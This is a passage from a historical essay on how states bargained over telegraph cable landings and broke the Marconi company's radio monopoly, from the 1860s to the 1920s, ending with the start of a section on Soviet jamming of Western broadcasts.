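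The Far Eastern tariffs give this argument little support. The 1904 agreements set the rate between Europe and China at 5.50 francs a word, whether a message went through India or Siberia, and forbade members to undercut each other. The German-Dutch company had given up the right to compete on price before it laid its first cable. On the Atlantic, Germany's partner was the Commercial Cable Company, whose general manager was an honorary member of the German board, so a price war there seems unlikely.

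Rates in the Far East did fall later, but the pressure came from Japan. Great Northern's concession there was due to expire in 1912, and Britain's Postmaster-General feared that Japan would then arrange cheap telegrams to Europe over Russia's land lines, bypassing the cable companies. In late 1907 he asked the companies to lower their rates so that Japan would have no reason to do this. Eastern and Great Northern agreed in principle, while Commercial Pacific refused. The German-Dutch company favoured the cuts but did not bring them about.

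The talks lasted until August 1913. The rate between Europe and Japan then fell from 6.05 francs a word to 4.88, with two more cuts bringing it to 3.47 as traffic grew. Rates to America did not change. Japan also gained the right to land its own cable at Shanghai, and in return agreed not to compete with the companies for through traffic.

Japan's threat of a bypass worked because Russian land lines already existed and the companies needed a new concession from Japan. Carrying out Guilleaume's threat required years of building, and his company needed the incumbents' cooperation in the meantime. The German-Dutch cables may still have made the companies a little more cautious, though the records of a secret cartel would not necessarily show it. But the cables' clearest effect on price was the equal rate on the Siberian route, which applied only to German and Dutch senders.

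### Radio from Nauen and to Java

From 1911 the German government and navy planned a radio network to supplement the cables. They wanted coastal stations to reach ships, larger stations to connect the colonies with one another, and a link from Africa to Germany. The network was largely complete by August 1914. Its centre was a station at Nauen, near Berlin, run by the radio company Telefunken. Nauen could reach Kamina in Togo, about 5,500 kilometres away, which relayed messages to other German colonies.

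The German-Dutch telegraph company, the Deutsch-Niederländische Telegraphengesellschaft, joined the Pacific part of this plan. It put up half the capital for stations on Yap, Nauru, New Guinea and Samoa, expecting them to bring traffic to its cables. It also told shareholders that it wanted to learn the limits of the new technology.

Ships could not cut a radio link as they could a cable, but troops could capture its stations. The Germans blew up their station at Kamina in late August 1914 as British and French troops approached, and Germany soon lost its Pacific stations too. The Nauen station survived because it was in Germany. It could still send orders to distant ships and messages to the United States, where German companies had built a receiving station at Sayville, near New York. But Sayville could operate only as long as the US government allowed it, and the US Navy took it over in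 1915.

The Nauen transmitter kept Germany in touch with its fleet, but Britain could pick up its messages with a receiver, so their secrecy now depended entirely on codes. In August 1914 the Russians recovered a German naval codebook from the wrecked cruiser Magdeburg and passed a copy to Britain. Messages intercepted from Nauen gave Room 40, the British navy's codebreaking unit, material to work on.

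The Dutch drew a similar lesson from Yap. Borm writes that the loss of the German-Dutch line gave them an important reason to develop a wireless connection with Java. It opened in 1923, which was 24 years after the British censorship. Messages no longer had to pass through a relay station that Britain, Germany or Japan could close, but anyone in range could now intercept them.

The programmes compare as follows on continuity, bargaining leverage and denial power:

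| Programme | Continuity | Bargaining leverage | Denial power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch share in the German-Dutch company | Lost in October 1914 | Weak: an equal price on the Siberian route | None, since Germany held the hub |
| German cables | Lost in August 1914 | Limited: a place in the cartel | Slight: over traffic through Yap |
| French programme | Untested against Britain | None shown against Britain | Some: blocked Germany's line to Brazil until 1910 |
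| Nauen | Partly kept during the war, but open to interception | None shown | None |
| Java wireless link | Gained in 1923, but open to interception | None shown | None |

Germany's score for leverage is debatable. Eastern had opposed the landing at Guam and the equal tariff through America, so admitting the German-Dutch company to the market was not its first choice. But Eastern and Great Northern had already decided that it was wiser to absorb newcomers than to fight them, and they kept most of the revenue. Ahvenainen puts the negotiating power of the French, Dutch and German companies at "a tenth of a franc's worth".

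## What did states gain by controlling where cables could land?

The French, Dutch and German companies owned cables but had little to bargain with. Other states owned hardly any cables, but they had coasts and customers that the cable companies needed. A government could easily refuse landing rights, but the leverage this gave it varied widely. The United States used it to make a British company give up monopolies in South America, while China spent ten years failing to remove a short line of Danish telegraph poles near Shanghai.

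### The Ottoman line to India and the ways round it

After the Red Sea cable of 1859 failed, Britain still had no telegraph to India, and the obvious land route crossed the Ottoman Empire. The Ottoman government had begun a line from Constantinople to Baghdad in 1858 with British engineers, but insisted on operating the line itself. Perceval, who worked on the next stretch, recalls in *The Telegraph in the Desert* that Britain then obtained the Sultan's permission for a line from Baghdad to Basra and a branch towards Persia.

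The British *Memorandum on the Indo-European Telegraph Department and Narrative of Events* gives the terms between the Ottomans and the British. The Ottomans maintained the land lines at their own expense. They appointed the director of the joint station at the mouth of the Shatt al-Arab, where India's Persian Gulf cable came ashore. The British had their own office there, and the director could not interfere in its internal running. The Ottomans promised to post clerks with adequate English at Baghdad, at Fao on the Gulf and at most stations on the way to Constantinople. They received an advance of £26,266 for materials and finished repaying it in 1875-76.

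Britain probably accepted Ottoman control because it had no better route at the time, but it was already building one. On 27 January 1865 the Indo-European Telegraph Department, which the Indian government financed, finished a line across Persia from Tehran to Bushire, where it met the same Gulf cable. The Ottoman line from Baghdad to Fao was finished six days later, on 2 February. The Ottomans could still obstruct the Persian route for a while, because one branch of it ran through Baghdad. Goldsmid's *Telegraph and travel* quotes a report from early 1865 that the Turks in Baghdad were refusing British messages.

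Persia also fought over control. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Indo-European Telegraph Department* describes how disputes between the department and the Persian minister of science kept traffic off the line for most of 1865. Under the convention that settled them, Britain acknowledged the minister as head of all telegraphs in the country. In return, 50 British officers could operate the line for up to five years while they trained Persians to replace them, but the department did not leave until 1931.

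The Ottomans soon lost most of the traffic to India. According to Ahvenainen, their line was down more often than it worked. Messages could take weeks and arrive unintelligible. In 1870 two better routes opened. Werner von Siemens's Indo-European Telegraph Company ran a line under one management from London through Prussia and Russia to Tehran, and a new British cable ran down the Red Sea to Bombay via Aden. The Red Sea route still crossed Egypt, but the Sultan ruled there only in name.

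The Ottoman line would have kept more of its business if it had been well run, since senders had good reason to complain. But Britain had tried a Red Sea route before the Ottoman line existed and would surely have tried again, because it wanted a route to India that no foreign government could close. Ahvenainen notes that the old land routes survived as possible competitors and so kept the new ones up to standard. This helped senders but did little for the Ottoman treasury. In 1904, when the cable companies divided up the price of a telegram from Europe through India to the Dutch East Indies, the Ottoman administration received no share.

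The Ottoman government also depended on the Eastern Telegraph Company. The government owned the Red Sea cable from Jeddah to Suakin, but the company laid it in 1882 and maintained it for decades, according to *The Eastern Telegraph Company in the Ottoman Empire*. The government had wanted full control of telegraphy on its territory, but it had no cable ships to exercise that control at sea.

### The cables that China had refused

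In 1870 both the British and the Danish cable companies wanted to reach Shanghai. Thomas Wade, the British minister in Peking, got permission for a cable to end in a hulk, an old ship at anchor, but the Chinese would not let it touch land, telling him that "Water must be water, land must be land." They refused the Danish Great Northern company altogether, because if they let the Danes in, Russia could claim a line across the Gobi that China had earlier promised it, and every other foreign applicant would expect the same treatment.

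According to Ahvenainen, Great Northern's crew laid cable up the Yangtze anyway, without a permit, and carried the end into Shanghai's foreign settlement in the dark on 8 December 1870. The line to Hong Kong opened in April 1871. The company also landed without permission at Amoy in 1873. It replaced the vulnerable river section at Shanghai with wires on poles from Woosung, on the coast.

China had the legal right to object, and it did. When thieves cut up the cable, local officials said the cable was no concern of theirs because no treaty mentioned it. In October 1873 Prince Kung, head of the foreign ministry (the Tsungli Yamen), demanded that the company take down the Woosung poles at once. The foreign consuls did not answer, and the poles stayed. Denmark asked other governments for help. In a note in the US State Department records, the Danish side points out that Chinese magistrates had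 visited the stations and sent telegrams of their own. Britain, France and Russia did not rule out using warships. At the end of 1874 six foreign envoys in Peking handed in identical notes, and the Chinese government told its provincial authorities to consider how to protect cables it had never authorised.

China was in a better position once it had its own telegraph. In 1881 the statesman Li Hung-chang had the Danes build a line of about 1,300 kilometres from Shanghai to Tientsin and train its Chinese staff. That June he approved an agreement giving Great Northern a twenty-year monopoly on foreign cable landings. China agreed not to build lines that competed with the company's cables, and telegrams without a chosen route would go north through Russia. China's foreign office and its diplomats abroad could send telegrams free on the company's cables. The deal may also have protected China's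 young telegraph from other foreign firms, but Ahvenainen finds it hard to see what else Li expected from it, and Li soon had doubts.

Other governments objected at once. The United States wanted a Pacific cable some day, and Britain wanted its own company to have a share. The Chinese government gave contradictory answers. In December 1881 Li assured Great Northern's agent that the foreign ministry had ratified the agreement. That same month Prince Kung wrote to the American legation that nobody had submitted it to the emperor, and promised that an American cable would get satisfactory terms. Holcombe reported this to Washington as a remarkable concession (*Mr. Holcombe to Mr. Blaine*, 1881). Delay was perhaps China's best tactic, since it left Great Northern without a monopoly and gave the other powers no open refusal to protest against.

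In 1883 the Eastern group's Far Eastern company, which was British, wanted to bring its cable ashore, and this time China imposed strict conditions. The company had a loaded cable ship waiting at Hong Kong at a cost of £300 a day. Chinese officials insisted that the permit of 1870 covered only a cable ending on a hulk, and then could not find anywhere to anchor one. Under the agreements of March and May 1883, the cable could land at Woosung but go no further, and its messages travelled on to Shanghai over two wires of a Chinese-owned line. The company could also connect to one port on the southern coast, either Foochow or Swatow, but only from a hulk. In the same weeks Peking ordered the destruction of the Danish line at Woosung, and its owner, Great Northern, sold it to the Chinese telegraph administration and gave up its local business.

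Britain had wanted to land without any of these restrictions, so Chinese obstruction did change its company's terms. The Danish line had stayed in place despite a similar order ten years earlier. China seems to have had more success this time because it could now offer something in place of the foreign wires, including traffic from an expanding inland network.

Britain also used its control of cable landings as leverage against China. In 1882 a Canton company, Wa-Hop, applied to land its cable in Hong Kong, and the colony refused on orders from London. Britain's representative then told the Chinese government that Chinese companies could expect no landings on British territory while China kept British cables off its shore.

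At the end of the century, China lost much of what it had won. In 1899 the two companies finally obtained exclusive rights until the end of 1910. During the Boxer Rebellion of 1900, rebels destroyed the land lines in the north while foreign troops marched on Peking. The telegraph administration urgently needed a sea cable from Shanghai to the north, and only the companies could lay it. They did so within weeks, and in exchange China extended all their agreements to 31 December 1930. The French landed a cable at Amoy in 1901 without asking China. *Circuits of Power* (Wei 2018) traces Chinese attempts between 1912 and 1945 to recover control of the cables.

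### Japan and the cost of a long concession

Japan's first convention with Great Northern, in September 1870, was cautious. It let the company land cables at Nagasaki and Yokohama and made damaging them a crime, but it subjected the company's foreign staff to Japanese law and granted no monopoly. The company also gradually dropped its request to operate inside the country, so Japan never had anything like the Woosung line.

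In 1882 Japan granted Great Northern a right it had previously withheld, the exclusive right to cable traffic between Japan and the Asian mainland, for twenty years. The company needed new cables beside its old ones and wanted security for the investment. In return, it offered to duplicate the lines from Nagasaki to Shanghai and Vladivostok, lay a new one to Korea and carry Japanese government telegrams at half price. Another clause extended the term by up to ten years if other governments with an interest in the lines extended the company's rights for a comparable period.

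That clause made Japan's decision depend partly on Russia and China. Both renewed the company's rights, so in March 1900 Japan had to sign an extension to the end of 1912. Its foreign minister told the British minister that this was against his government's wishes. By then the monopoly had interfered with Japan's foreign policy. When war broke out with China in 1894, Japan tried to buy the Korean cable, but the company refused to sell. After Japan won Formosa, which had a cable to the Chinese mainland, it had to agree not to use that cable for traffic between Japan and the mainland.

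Users paid for the monopoly too. Great Northern's dividends were 13 to 15 per cent at the turn of the century, against about 7 per cent for its British partner, which had to run some lines that made little money. In 1908 the Japanese foreign minister, Count Hayashi, cited those dividends to argue that Great Northern could afford lower rates.

Japan was more forceful after its war with Russia. During the war its army had laid a cable to the Liaotung peninsula in Manchuria, and in September 1906 Japan opened it to the public. Great Northern protested that this broke the concession. Hayashi replied that the cable was an internal Japanese line, because Japan now held the territory at the other end. The company lacked the means to defeat this convenient argument, and its directors knew they would need Japan's agreement again in 1912. This led to the lower rates and the landing at Shanghai that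 Japan obtained in 1913. For thirty years Japan's landing right had brought it half-price official telegrams and three cables, and it regained most of its leverage only as the concession ran out.

### The American demand for reciprocity

The United States government began to bargain over landings in 1869. The French government had granted a French company the exclusive right to cable communication between France and the United States for a long term of years. President Ulysses S. Grant refused to let the company land its cable until American companies had an equal right to land theirs in France. The company gave up its exclusive right and brought its cable ashore that July.

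Grant admitted in his December 1875 message to Congress (*State of the Union Addresses*) that the success was only partial. The French line soon came under the control of the companies that ran the British Atlantic cables, so the public gained a spare line but no competition. When an independent company laid a new cable in 1875, the older companies cut their rates, then raised them again as soon as the new cable broke.

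Grant therefore set four conditions for future landings:

1. The country at the other end had to let American lines land there and connect with its land lines.
2. The company could not merge with another cable company or fix prices with one.
3. Official messages had to go first.
4. Governments had to be able to limit the charges.

In 1875, President Grant said that he would enforce his conditions for landing cables unless Congress decided otherwise, and Congress passed no general law for forty-five years. George Grafton Wilson (1922), in *Landing and Operation of Submarine Cables in the United States*, judges that later practice mostly followed the same policy, apart from occasional rulings. Control over landings could also miss foreign ownership, and Washington did not know that the "American" Pacific cable of 1903 was three-quarters foreign-owned.

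The largest test came at Miami, where Western Union planned to land a cable as part of a new route to Brazil. According to the appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Western Union Telegraph Co* (1921), Western Union would lay the cable from Miami Beach to Barbados, and the Western Telegraph Company, the British Eastern group's arm in South America, would continue it to Brazil. Brazil had given the British company a monopoly on cables between Brazilian ports, which kept American companies from running a direct line from the United States. The Miami cable would thus have given the British company access to American customers while its American rivals stayed out of Brazil.

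The ship Colonia left London on 15 July 1920 with 7,322 tons of cable. According to PK Porthcurno's *Colonia vs the U.S. Navy*, a Western Union representative met the ship in Virginia on 31 July and told those aboard that the company had no landing licence. A week later, Dominion's *Blocking a Cable* (1920) reported that President Woodrow Wilson had ordered five destroyers to patrol off Florida and prevent the landing, by force if necessary. The British ambassador told the ship's captain to wait for instructions. Documents that the State Department lists under *Refusal by the United States Government to grant the Western Union Telegraph* cover British efforts to keep British cable ships from attempting the landing.

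In late August a rear admiral at Miami even stopped Western Union from laying a short cable between Miami and Miami Beach. The company had the usual War Department permit and said it needed the link for its Key West traffic whatever happened about Barbados. The Navy left no gap the company could use later.

It was much less clear that a President could do this without a law authorizing it. Western Union sued, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court. According to Dominion's *Foreign Cables* (1921), Charles Evans Hughes, the new Secretary of State, told a House committee that the suit had created an emergency. He feared that rich foreign cable companies would stifle American competition. Congress passed the Cable Landing License Act on 27 May 1921, while the case was still pending.

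The US Congress's *An Act Relating to the landing and operation of submarine cables*, of May 27, 1921, requires a written licence from the President to land or operate any cable that connects the United States "directly or indirectly" with a foreign country. The word "indirectly" prevents a company from avoiding the rule by bringing a line to a neighbouring country and crossing from there. The President may withhold or revoke a licence if doing so will help to secure landing rights abroad, which turned Grant's bargaining position into law. The Act also forbids licences that grant exclusive rights. The licensing power still exists, although Presidents have delegated it to the Federal Communications Commission since 1954, according to the legal notes on CustomsMobile.

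The British company then offered to surrender its exclusive rights on the east coast of South America on two conditions, which Hughes described in a July 1922 US State Department telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Harvey)*. All the South American governments concerned had to agree, and All America had to give up its own monopolies on the west coast, so reciprocity required a concession from an American company too. Hughes was still withholding the Miami licence until Argentina consented, and Western Union received it later that year.

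This case is unusually strong evidence that control over landings gave states leverage. The United States withheld a landing for two years, stating that it would consent only if the British company gave up an exclusive right the company valued, and the company gave it up. Brazil, which had granted that right, was only one of several governments whose consent the two sides had to obtain.

### Portugal and the Azores

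The Azores were a natural relay point between Europe and North America, and Portugal let companies from several countries land cables there. A British company connected the islands with Lisbon in 1893, and Germany's Atlantic cables passed through them from 1900. Portugal gained a link to a remote part of its territory and a place on the busiest ocean route.

But Portugal was weak and Britain was its old ally. When American companies sought cable rights in the Azores after the First World War, Hughes took the matter up with London. In the same telegram of July 1922, he accused Britain of trying to preserve British companies' control there. He insisted that the Azores had nothing to do with the Miami licence, but he in effect linked the two by telling his ambassador to warn the Foreign Office that the United States "cannot fail to be influenced" by British opposition. Portugal's own records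 might show it taking a more active part, but in this exchange two stronger states were arguing over who could land cables on its islands. Western Union laid a cable there in 1924.

### Why the same right had such different value

What a state gained depended partly on whether it was the messages' destination or only on their route. The Ottoman Empire and Persia lay on the way to India, so a company could bypass them once it had the money and technology for another route. The United States was the destination. A company could approach it through Canada or Cuba but still had to connect with American lines, which is why the law of 1921 also covered indirect connections. States that now offer sites for AI data centres face a similar question about how easily they can be replaced, since a developer can often build elsewhere.

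A large market was not enough by itself, however. China's trade drew the companies to Shanghai, yet they could land cables there without permission. They could use the foreign settlement, a piece of the coast that China did not control, and the foreign merchants who sent most of the telegrams took their side. Britain also held Hong Kong, close to Canton. Above all, China could not use force against a Danish ship without risking a quarrel with several great powers. The United States, by contrast, could send destroyers, and Britain, with the world's strongest cable industry, told its own ship to wait.

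Technical skill mattered mostly because it determined who depended on whom after a cable landed. The Ottomans could not keep a land line in good order or lay a sea cable. China built its network with Danish engineers and had nearly 200 stations by the 1890s, but in 1900 it still had to buy a sea cable from the companies it was trying to resist. Japan ordered its first cable ship from Glasgow after its war with China in 1894-95, and ten years later it could open a line on its own.

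A government that grants a long concession gives up its leverage when it signs. China and Japan granted concessions lasting decades, while an American licence was non-exclusive and the President could revoke it. They were not free to copy the American terms, because companies would pay to reach American customers without a monopoly, but Great Northern wanted one as security for its eastern cables. It put the cost of duplicating them at about two million pounds and doubted that traffic would grow enough to repay it.

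This makes it hard to say how much each condition contributed, since the United States had nearly all of them at once. Japan is the most useful comparison, because it faced the same company, Great Northern, in 1882 and in 1912. In between, it had gained a much stronger navy, a cable ship and territory on the mainland, and it could threaten to send its traffic over Russian land lines. Britain, which wanted its own cable between Hong Kong and Japan, had also stopped supporting Great Northern's monopoly. The company's negotiators, who had refused to sell the Korean cable in the 1890s, noticed the change and offered it to Japan themselves in 1907.

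## How did states break the Marconi company's hold on radio?

The cable companies were powerful partly because cables were expensive and hard to duplicate. Radio looked easier to enter, since a newcomer needed only a transmitter and a mast. Yet the company that the Italian inventor Guglielmo Marconi founded in London in 1897 led the business within a few years. It protected its lead by refusing to exchange messages with anyone who used another maker's equipment.

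### How the company tied ships to its network

Ships were radio's first important customers, because no cable could reach them. The Marconi company put sets on merchant ships, supplied the operators, and built shore stations to answer them. Until 1906 it would only lease its equipment, according to *The Continuous Wave* (Aitken, 1985), a history of early American radio. When it did sell, it preferred to sell whole systems rather than parts that buyers could combine with other makes. Except in emergencies, its operators did not answer calls from rival sets.

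Because of this refusal, each new Marconi shore station made Marconi sets more useful, but not those of its rivals. A competitor therefore needed a chain of shore stations as well as a good transmitter. A shipowner who gave up a Marconi lease lost the set, the operator and the ability to call Marconi stations, so the network became harder to leave as the company added stations.

Marconi's representatives argued that all other systems infringed his patents and, with some force, that rivals should not profit from coastal stations the company had built at great expense. Balbi's *How Marconi Shaped the Italian Wireless Policy* reports that Marconi also told the Italian government in January 1904 that different makes of equipment could not work together. This was wrong. At a 1906 conference, the American delegates reported that the US Navy had been using eight systems on its ships and coasts,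 with satisfactory results over three years of experiments (text of the statement in Tower, 1906, *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State*). The barrier was a company rule, so a government could overcome it by getting the rule changed, without waiting for a better invention.

Governments noticed the rule in March 1902, when Prince Heinrich of Prussia, the Kaiser's brother, sailed home from the United States on the liner Deutschland. The ship carried a German radio set, and Marconi stations would not take his messages. Balbi writes that Germany, France and the United States saw the refusal as a British attempt to keep the control of telecommunications that Britain already had through the telegraph cables. Aitken doubts that the company saw itself as a tool of the British government, but foreign governments acted on the suspicion that it was one.

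### Italy signs and Germany merges

Italy instead tied itself to the company by contract. In 1901 Marconi offered the Italian armed forces his patents for free. Italy then agreed that its stations would exchange commercial messages only with Marconi stations for 14 years from February 1903, except in emergencies. In September 1903 Italy asked him to relax this restriction, and he refused.

In 1905 Marconi, citing hostile Italian newspapers, offered to cancel the agreement. The ministry declined because it would have lost the free patents, and a letter from the company's managing director, Cuthbert Hall, suggests that he had expected this. From 1903 the company also paid Luigi Solari, a naval officer who represented Italy at the first international radio conference that year. Like Japan with its cable concession, Italy had received something useful at the start and then had little left to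 bargain with.

Germany had two radio groups of its own, Slaby-Arco and Braun-Siemens-Halske. In 1903 the Kaiser ordered them to merge into a company that became known as Telefunken. The state could do this because both groups were German. It strongly supported the new company, but the merger ended competition between its two domestic suppliers.

Telefunken gave German ships and the German navy a steady supply of equipment from a strong company that Britain did not control. It also sold abroad. The US Navy bought large quantities of German-built equipment, and Sweden used a Telefunken station at Karlsberg. The high-power station at Nauen later became Germany's wartime substitute for its cables. But the Berlin merger that created Telefunken could not make a Marconi operator near New York answer a German liner. Germany needed the cooperation of the governments that had authority over the ships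 and shore stations on Marconi's network. Telefunken later pooled patents with the Marconi company, much as the German-Dutch cable company had joined the cartel it was meant to escape.

### The Berlin conferences

The German government invited eight other states to Berlin from 4 to 13 August 1903. Its delegate attacked the Marconi monopoly directly and warned, in the words of a summary held by the ITU, of a war of all against all. Germany and France argued that nobody could yet tell which system was best. Solari replied that a free market would bring incompatible equipment and confusion, and proposed that everyone adopt a single system for the time being. He claimed to have no fixed preference, but only Marconi's system met the standards he described.

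Britain suggested compensating companies that had already built a commercial network, for example by charging more for messages from ships with other equipment. This would have dealt with Marconi's complaint about free riders without allowing it to refuse their messages, but the conference did not adopt the proposal.

At the 1903 Berlin conference, seven of the nine delegations (Germany, Austria, Hungary, France, Russia, Spain and the United States) supported a protocol requiring coastal stations to accept ships' telegrams whatever radio equipment the ships used. *Final Protocol, First International Radio Telegraphic Conference, Berlin, 1903* (Howeth, 1963) reprints the text from Howeth's official history of US Navy communications. Britain entered a general reservation. Italy said it could accept the rule only if every system was guaranteed to work well, and added that its contracts with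 Marconi obliged it to keep technical details secret. The protocol was only a proposal to governments, so the company could carry on as before.

Britain began to require licences for radio stations in 1904, which gave it more say over the company's coastal network. At a larger conference that opened on 3 October 1906, its delegates now accepted compulsory exchange of messages between ship and shore, provided that governments could exempt some stations. Hall complained of a "volte face" and encouraged the Italian delegate to protest to London.

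Exchange between ships was more contentious. Tower, the American ambassador and a delegate, reported that the United States was at first the only country demanding it. The chief British delegate promised to "fight us tooth and nail". Britain then offered to accept messages about saving life and property, and Germany proposed adding messages about navigation. The Americans rejected both compromises and won by what Tower called an almost unanimous vote. His account flatters his own delegation, but the signatures confirm the result.

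The treaty of 3 November 1906 had 27 signatories, counting Austria and Hungary separately. Article 3 obliged coastal stations and ships to exchange telegrams "without distinction of the wireless telegraph system adopted", in the translation printed in the U.S. Navy's *International Wireless Telegraph Convention* (1907). The same rule for communication between ships went into a supplementary agreement, because Britain could not sign it without breaking its contracts with Marconi. Twenty-one signatories joined this agreement, but Britain, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Persia and Portugal did not. The treaty came into force on 1 July 1908.

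Governments could enforce the rule because ships had to come within reach of their coasts. Each party had to impose it on private stations in its territory and on ships under its flag. Article 14 also let members set their own terms for messages from ships outside the treaty and allowed their coastal stations to refuse to transmit to those ships, a tactic the company itself had used.

The other states won British consent with an exemption clause. It let a government exempt chosen stations from Article 3 if it opened others in the same area that served everyone. Eighteen signatories declared at once that they would not use this right. Italy signed on the condition that it would not ratify until its contracts with Marconi expired or the company agreed to change them.

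He did so in February 1911, after France and Germany had pressed the Italian government. Italian shore stations could then answer French and German ships, and Italian ships in foreign waters could exchange messages with any other ship. The company called this a sacrifice, made so that Italy could ratify the treaty and attend the 1912 London conference. By then the company had dropped its refusal policy altogether. The London conference met soon after the sinking of the Titanic and moved the duty of ships to exchange messages with each other into the main treaty (FCDO, 1913).

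The states had therefore made a foreign company permanently abandon a policy it had defended for a decade. The treaty took away the company's power to shut out rival users, but the company stayed large. In 1912 its American subsidiary absorbed United Wireless, a bankrupt competitor, and became by far the biggest operator in the United States.

### The US Navy and the alternator

The Berlin rules covered ships and the coastal stations that served them, but not ownership of the high-power stations that sent telegrams between continents. The company still hoped to lead that business.

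The Marconi company's weakness was its transmitters. Early radio used sparks, each of which sent out a burst of waves that quickly died away and spread its energy over many frequencies, causing interference. A continuous wave keeps to one frequency, so it is easier to tune in and leaves more room for other stations. The company had led the world in spark equipment, but in 1914 it had no powerful continuous-wave transmitter and was not building one. The American firm General Electric had the Alexanderson alternator, a generator that ran fast enough to produce radio waves directly.

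Marconi's company tried to buy exclusive use of General Electric's transmitter. Early in 1919 it offered $3,048,000 for 24 complete transmitters, and then another $1 million towards development costs, according to Howeth (1963), in *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America*. General Electric wanted royalties instead. Stanford Hooper, who ran the US Navy's radio division, heard from a friend at General Electric that a deal was close. He arranged a meeting in New York on 8 April, where Rear Admiral William Bullard, the Navy's new head of communications, asked General Electric's executives not to sell to either the British or the American Marconi company.

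Bullard appealed to the executives' patriotism, and privately told Owen Young, a vice-president, that President Wilson wanted the sale stopped. Aitken finds that Bullard had come from Paris with only a vague instruction to look after American radio interests, and that Hooper had supplied the details. The executives pointed out that they had spent heavily on the alternator and that Marconi was the only large customer. Hooper then proposed a new American company that would operate the machines and have the Navy's help in getting a monopoly of long-distance radio.

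The Navy had several things to offer. It had run the American Marconi company's high-power stations since 1917, including the one in New Jersey where General Electric had installed its alternator. It owned patents on a rival continuous-wave transmitter, the Poulsen arc, and had bought the seized Telefunken patents for $1,500. Under a draft contract, the new company would receive permanent frequencies and ownership of government radio patents. But Josephus Daniels, the Secretary of the Navy, wanted the government to own radio. When he returned from Europe in May, he refused to sign without consulting Congress, and the contract lapsed.

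General Electric went ahead without it. Few of the firm's executives were still keen on the talks with Marconi, which had been difficult, so the Navy had given them a respectable way to end the talks as well as a reason to. General Electric now needed the American Marconi company's stations and staff, and its representatives spent two months in London negotiating for the British-owned shares. The British directors were reluctant to sell, but they believed Congress might ban foreign control of radio stations on American territory, and on 5 September 1919 they sold 364,826 shares.

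The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was formed on 17 October and took over the American Marconi business in November. Only US citizens could be directors or officers. Foreigners could hold and vote no more than 20 per cent of the stock, and their shares had to be marked "Foreign Share Certificate". The government could send a representative to board meetings, and Wilson approved Bullard for the role.

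This changed who owned American stations, against the wishes of the British directors, but it did not keep the alternator from Marconi for long. General Electric helped install one at Marconi's Carnarvon station in Wales in 1920 and 1921. Poland got one in 1923 and Sweden in 1924, while Japan built its own from General Electric's plans. RCA also made a traffic agreement with the British company before the end of 1919. In 1921 the British, French and German companies joined RCA in a South American consortium, making the United States a leading member of an international cartel. Each company held an equal share, and an American chairman had a veto.

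Sweden had almost nothing to bargain with. It wanted one alternator, so that it could reach America without British control, while Marconi wanted about 25. The Swedish minister in Washington hurried to see Bullard in April 1919 when he learned how far the Marconi talks had gone, but Hooper had already persuaded Bullard to act. Sweden kept its chance of getting a machine because two stronger countries were rivals, not because of Swedish pressure.

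### RCA becomes the new Marconi

No single American firm had enough patents to build a complete modern radio system. The most important part was the vacuum tube, a glass bulb that could amplify weak signals and generate continuous waves. A court had held that the three-element tube infringed a Marconi patent on an earlier two-element version, but had also barred the Marconi company from using the three-element tube without a licence. In January 1920 the Navy therefore asked General Electric and the telephone company AT&T to settle their patent disputes.

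They agreed that July to share their radio patents, and the agreement also covered RCA. Westinghouse, another electrical manufacturer, joined the pool in 1921 after buying strong patents of its own. RCA sold the group's equipment, of which General Electric made 60 percent and Westinghouse 40 percent.

For more than two years General Electric was the only legal American maker of three-element tubes for public sale, and RCA controlled the sales. RCA refused to supply tubes to competing operators, or to shipowners who did not buy or lease its equipment or use its maintenance service. Many of RCA's managers came from American Marconi, and Hooper complained to Young in January 1921 that they had gone back to "the same old Marconi idea" of a chain of coastal stations supported by a monopoly on ships.

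The Navy had helped to create RCA but now had little control over it. The company had already refused to exchange patent licences with the government. In April 1922 its directors agreed to supply competing ship services, but only under restrictive licences. When the State and Navy departments supported a plan by a smaller firm, Federal Telegraph, for a link with China, RCA at first tried to replace the plan with an international consortium. It ended up owning 70 per cent of the company formed to build the stations.

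Public anger over RCA's patent suits led Congress to order a Federal Trade Commission inquiry. The government brought an antitrust case in 1930, and a 1932 settlement separated RCA from General Electric and Westinghouse. Removing British control had therefore left the public with a private monopoly for more than a decade. Young argued that competing American stations would only let foreigners play them against each other. That was a reasonable worry about bargaining abroad, but it does not explain why American shipowners could not buy tubes.

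### Policy or better technology?

Technical change explains little of the result at Berlin. Sets from different makers could already communicate, and the Marconi company's refusal to exchange messages with rival sets ended because governments required exchange and kept pressing the countries that held out. Rival equipment still mattered, because without Telefunken and other makers the rule would have had nobody to protect. The Marconi company might also have dropped its policy in time, as more ships carried other sets and the refusal lost it more business. But it was still resisting in Italy in 1910, two years after the treaty came into force.

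The United States had a technological opening in 1919 because Marconi had stayed with spark transmitters for too long. The opening would not have lasted, since, as Howeth (1963) writes in *Post-War Research and Development of Radio Communication Equipment*, wartime progress already pointed towards vacuum-tube transmitters. Few people acted on this at first. In 1920 RCA was planning ten large alternators for a single site on Long Island, according to the website United States Early Radio History. The Navy's draft contract had also been based on the assumption that long-distance radio needed long waves and that short waves worked only over shorter ranges.

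By the mid-1920s, engineers were sending radio signals across oceans on short waves with far less power, and Marconi's company was among the leaders. In 1924 the British government ordered short-wave stations from the company to communicate with the dominions. If the Navy had done nothing more than keep the alternator from Marconi, the advantage this gave would have disappeared within about five years.

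But tubes alone would not have freed American radio so quickly. The Marconi patent that blocked the three-element tube did not expire until November 1922. RCA acquired the patent when it bought Marconi's American company, which removed the legal obstacle just as tubes were becoming essential.

The limit on foreign ownership outlasted the alternator. Congress wrote a similar one-fifth cap into the Radio Act of 1927 and kept it in the Communications Act of 1934. The cap depended on the government's power to license stations on American soil, which a new kind of transmitter did not weaken.

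## Could states control foreign broadcasts that crossed their borders?

A licensing rule like the American cap on foreign ownership could not be applied to a station that broadcast from abroad. Governments that objected to such a station's programmes tried interfering with its signal, putting pressure on its suppliers and advertisers, restricting viewers' dishes and changing the schedules of their own channels. Some also took their objections to the United Nations.

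### Jamming

The Soviet Union began jamming the Voice of America (VOA), the US government's foreign radio service, in February 1948, and the BBC two months later. It paused and resumed this jamming as relations with the West changed. R. Eugene Parta's *Trends in Listening to Western Broadcasters in the USSR* (Hoover Institution, 2007) lists one pause from 1963 until the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 and another that began in 1973 and, according to the Cold War Radio Museum, ended on 20 August 1980. The Soviet Union jammed Radio Liberty, a Munich station that the US government financed to report on Soviet affairs, without pause from March 1953 to November 1988.

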